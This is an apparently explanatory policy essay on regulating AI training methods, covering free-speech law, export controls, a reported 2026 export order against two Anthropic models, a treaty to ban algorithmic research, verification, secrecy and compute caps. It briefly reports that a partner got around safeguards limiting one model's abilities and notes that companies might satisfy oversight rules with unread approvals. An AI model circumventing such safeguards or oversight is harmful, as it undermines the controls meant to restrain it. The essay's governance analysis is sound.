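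In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech applies to it. US courts rarely accept licensing requirements for publication, and the judges objected especially to the discretion these export rules gave officials. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and no court could review their final decision.

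The ruling is no longer a precedent. According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2003 a district judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the remaining rules. But another federal appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also concluded that the First Amendment protects source code.

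A law that required a licence to publish training methods would probably face a similar challenge. A threshold of 2× looks less arbitrary than "national security", but officials who can choose the baseline and the test can often determine the result. Poor measurement would therefore weaken the law legally as well as technically.

Training methods may also have stronger free-speech protection than trained models. The court stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). A paper or readable training code closely resembles what Bernstein wanted to publish, but people can't read a model's billions of parameters as an explanation.

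Some encryption controls remain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) lifted controls on mass-market programs that anyone can obtain, and developers can publish encryption source code if they meet notification requirements. But the bureau still has special licensing arrangements for sales of some products to "more sensitive" government users.

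### What export law leaves open for training methods

US export law mostly exempts published research and software. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the export rules don't cover unclassified technology or software once its owner makes it public without restricting further distribution. Posting it online is enough. The exemption also covers manuscripts and algorithms that a researcher sends to co-authors or reviewers, intending to publish them. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that most open-source software is exempt for the same reason.

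The rule has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for computer files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. Under the firearm exception, the government can restrict a file even after someone has posted it online. Officials identify such a file by what it makes, without measuring how much better it is than an older design. They could try to write a similar exception for code that trains a particular kind of model, though it would probably face Bernstein's objection.

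The exemption doesn't cover methods that companies keep secret. If the government added a company's secret training method to its control list, the company might need a licence to share it abroad. It might also need one to explain the method to a foreign employee in California, because US law treats that conversation as a "deemed export". But unless the government changed the publication rule, the company could generally escape these controls by publishing the method, so the controls could give it a reason to publish.

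### The 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government used export law to restrict access to an AI company's models, not its training methods. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government said that a trusted partner, which turned out to be Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards meant to keep Fable from matching Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models.

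The government issued the order on June 12 and lifted it on June 30 after partially relaxing it. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of US export law directly against AI models. None of the reported terms covers how Anthropic trains the models.

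Officials could identify the two models by name without measuring anything, and the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic could comply within hours because the models ran on servers it controlled, but it couldn't have made its foreign researchers forget how to train them.

This kind of informal "presidential regulation" was fast, but legal scholars cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Similar bargaining over secret training methods would be even harder for outsiders to follow.

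### Banning research into better methods

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much broader control, a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

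It would also restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across many scattered computers, or for staying under the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A new international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

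Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for restricting algorithms as well as compute. First, if algorithms keep improving at 3× a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments might be neither able nor entitled to monitor them all. Second, progress can come in sudden jumps with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year.

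The draft treaty doesn't set a number for "significantly" or "dramatically", so officials would have to judge what qualifies. A complete ban on a subject is easier to apply than a 2× limit, because inspectors only have to decide what someone is working on. But the draft exempts research on particular applications, and useful methods developed for one application also work in others. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on machine translation, so officials applying this exemption in 2017 might well have approved the work.

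Safety research raises the same problem. The training behind InstructGPT served a central aim of safety research, getting a model to do what people ask, but it also made the model much more capable. A ban on anything that greatly improves capabilities would prohibit that training, but exempting safety research would allow a lot of capability research under that label.

Scher and colleagues describe restricting research as controversial and normally a bad idea. They acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, expose confidential information to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the risk of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, so someone who thinks that risk is very small has little reason to accept the ban.

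### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors can check chips more easily than algorithms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't performing a large training run, and checking that test results come from the right model. They think countries could verify many agreements if they allowed enough physical access. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, but most technical methods need years of development.

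A ban on algorithmic research isn't one of their three goals, and they list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for verification. But they consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to work for verifying many kinds of claims, including those about how companies develop AI.

The draft treaty relies heavily on these methods. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. There is a precedent for paying researchers as well. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

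How well this would work depends on how many people officials have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. It seems possible to interview 5,000 people regularly, but interviewing 70,000 would be much more intrusive and still wouldn't cover everyone who could have a good idea.

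Inspectors could also compare the code in approved training runs with a list of permitted methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research, and inspectors would not have to measure its efficiency. This check could catch methods used in medium-sized runs but not in the small runs that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection.

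### Keeping methods secret

A milder policy would let research continue but limit who learns the results. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about nuclear weapons by default, even if a private citizen discovers it, unless the government releases it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A 1951 law lets agencies forbid inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications, and officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on cryptography.

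Officials could impose secrecy on a training method without knowing its exact compute-equivalent gain. But they would have to judge which discoveries are valuable enough to hide before publication, when the evidence is weakest. Default secrecy avoids that judgment by covering useless methods as well as valuable ones.

Secrecy could have a large effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett, traces 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to their sources, and DeepSeek had developed only five. The share from outside may be higher, because companies tend to cite their own work. If other researchers had kept their methods secret, DeepSeek would have had to rediscover them or do without. The other 12 are already public, so secrecy now would affect only new ideas.

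Secrecy would also make claims about new methods less reliable. Wen and colleagues could check inventors' claims about new optimizers only because the methods were public. Outside safety researchers would know less about how companies build their models, and universities would find it harder to train new researchers.

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want more openness for these reasons. They argue that leading US and Chinese companies already understand most general measures of AI progress, so publishing them wouldn't change who is ahead. They make an exception for some new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, though someone would still have to identify them.

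### Limiting the compute for experiments

Governments could instead try to slow the discovery of new methods by capping researchers' compute. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so a cap might reduce the number of ideas they test. Regulators would enforce it by counting operations or chips, and wouldn't have to measure any method's efficiency.

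Barnett tested how many past discoveries such a cap would have stopped. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute for every experiment in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight P100 chips. The Chinchilla scaling law took about 10^23 FLOP. These totals, from his full list, show how many innovations would have fit under different limits:

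| Cap on total experiments for one innovation | Innovations under the cap |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 of 36 |
| 10^21 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2 | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |

Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, mostly because they arrange the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can test them without training a whole model. But some of these nine needed many chips at once, so a cap on hardware would have blocked them even though a cap on operations wouldn't have.

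Barnett estimates that a hardware cap equal to eight H100s would also have stopped only about half of the innovations. The true share may be higher, because hardware figures are missing for 13 of the 36 innovations, and ten of those 13 took more than 10^22 FLOP. However, researchers could have run a small cluster for longer. At 40% of peak speed, eight H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks.

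These results help explain why Scher and colleagues' treaty restricts research directly. Every innovation on the list fits under its 10^24 FLOP limit, and two-thirds fit under 10^22, where nobody would monitor the work. The treaty applies these limits to each training run rather than to a whole research project, so even more of the experiments would probably go unmonitored.

A simple count also treats all innovations as equally important, although the transformer and the Chinchilla correction probably mattered far more than most. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have stopped the Chinchilla experiments but not those that introduced the transformer. The cap might still have delayed the discovery of how well transformers work at large scale, and Barnett's method doesn't capture that delay.

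Discovery took more compute than his figures show, because papers seldom report failed experiments and he leaves out the earlier research that each paper built on. But researchers under a cap would also use less compute, by stopping unpromising experiments sooner and looking for methods that suit small models. His conclusion that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically is reasonable for the innovations he studied, but less certain for post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which he leaves out.

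Caps could have more effect in future. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the total used per innovation grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the typical one will take around 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A cap at that level would be well below the compute used to train leading models in 2025.

Enforcement would be harder than counting chips, because AI companies also use chips to serve customers. Barnett's example is an allowance of 10^21 FLOP a month. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use all of that to produce 5 billion tokens, so a company with a popular product would need an exemption for serving customers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish serving customers from running experiments.

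Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. This wouldn't stop small experiments inside one group, since 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform 10^21 operations in about five and a half hours.

A cap would also restrict safety experiments and ordinary academic research. Barnett accepts that slower algorithmic progress would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. Regulators could give safety researchers a larger allowance, but would then have to decide which projects qualify.

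### Limiting AI's role in AI research

Fist and colleagues propose preparing for a more selective slowdown. The government would first specify how much automation of AI research poses severe risks. If a company exceeded that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, and they worry that governments might do it badly.

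Regulators would need to measure how much AI contributes to research, or how much it speeds research up. The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of speed, and Anthropic has struggled to apply a speed-based threshold to itself. A regulator could avoid both measurements by prohibiting certain tasks, such as letting AI agents design and run training experiments without human approval. The regulator would then need access to company logs, and a company might satisfy the rule by having someone approve every request without reading it.

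Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this didn't matter much, because the models of the time didn't seem able to speed up progress substantially. It matters more now that companies have given AI more of their research.

Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse work that would violate an agreement. They think a few years of development would probably make this feasible for 2024 systems, but that it may be extremely hard for much more capable ones. It would also be hard to train a model to refuse capability research without making it less useful for safety research, since both involve writing training code and analysing experiments.

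### Compulsory reporting

Reporting rules restrict research least, but the current proposals would reveal little about algorithmic efficiency. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about the science of AI progress and the automation of research, but they advise against requiring this by law. They would limit legal mandates to subjects such as risk management, safety incidents, whistleblower protection and the principles that companies train their models to follow.

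Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 cover companies' internal AI models. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Officials would need to decide what counts as "materially", but a mistake would lead to an unnecessary or missing report and wouldn't directly stop anyone's research.

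Neither bill, as Fist and colleagues describe it, would require a company to report how much compute its new methods save. A law could require that, but regulators would learn more from the underlying results, such as the loss at several amounts of compute with and without a new method, because they could then compare methods themselves. Companies wouldn't have to run extra experiments if the law covered only tests they had already done, but they would still have good reason to worry about leaks.
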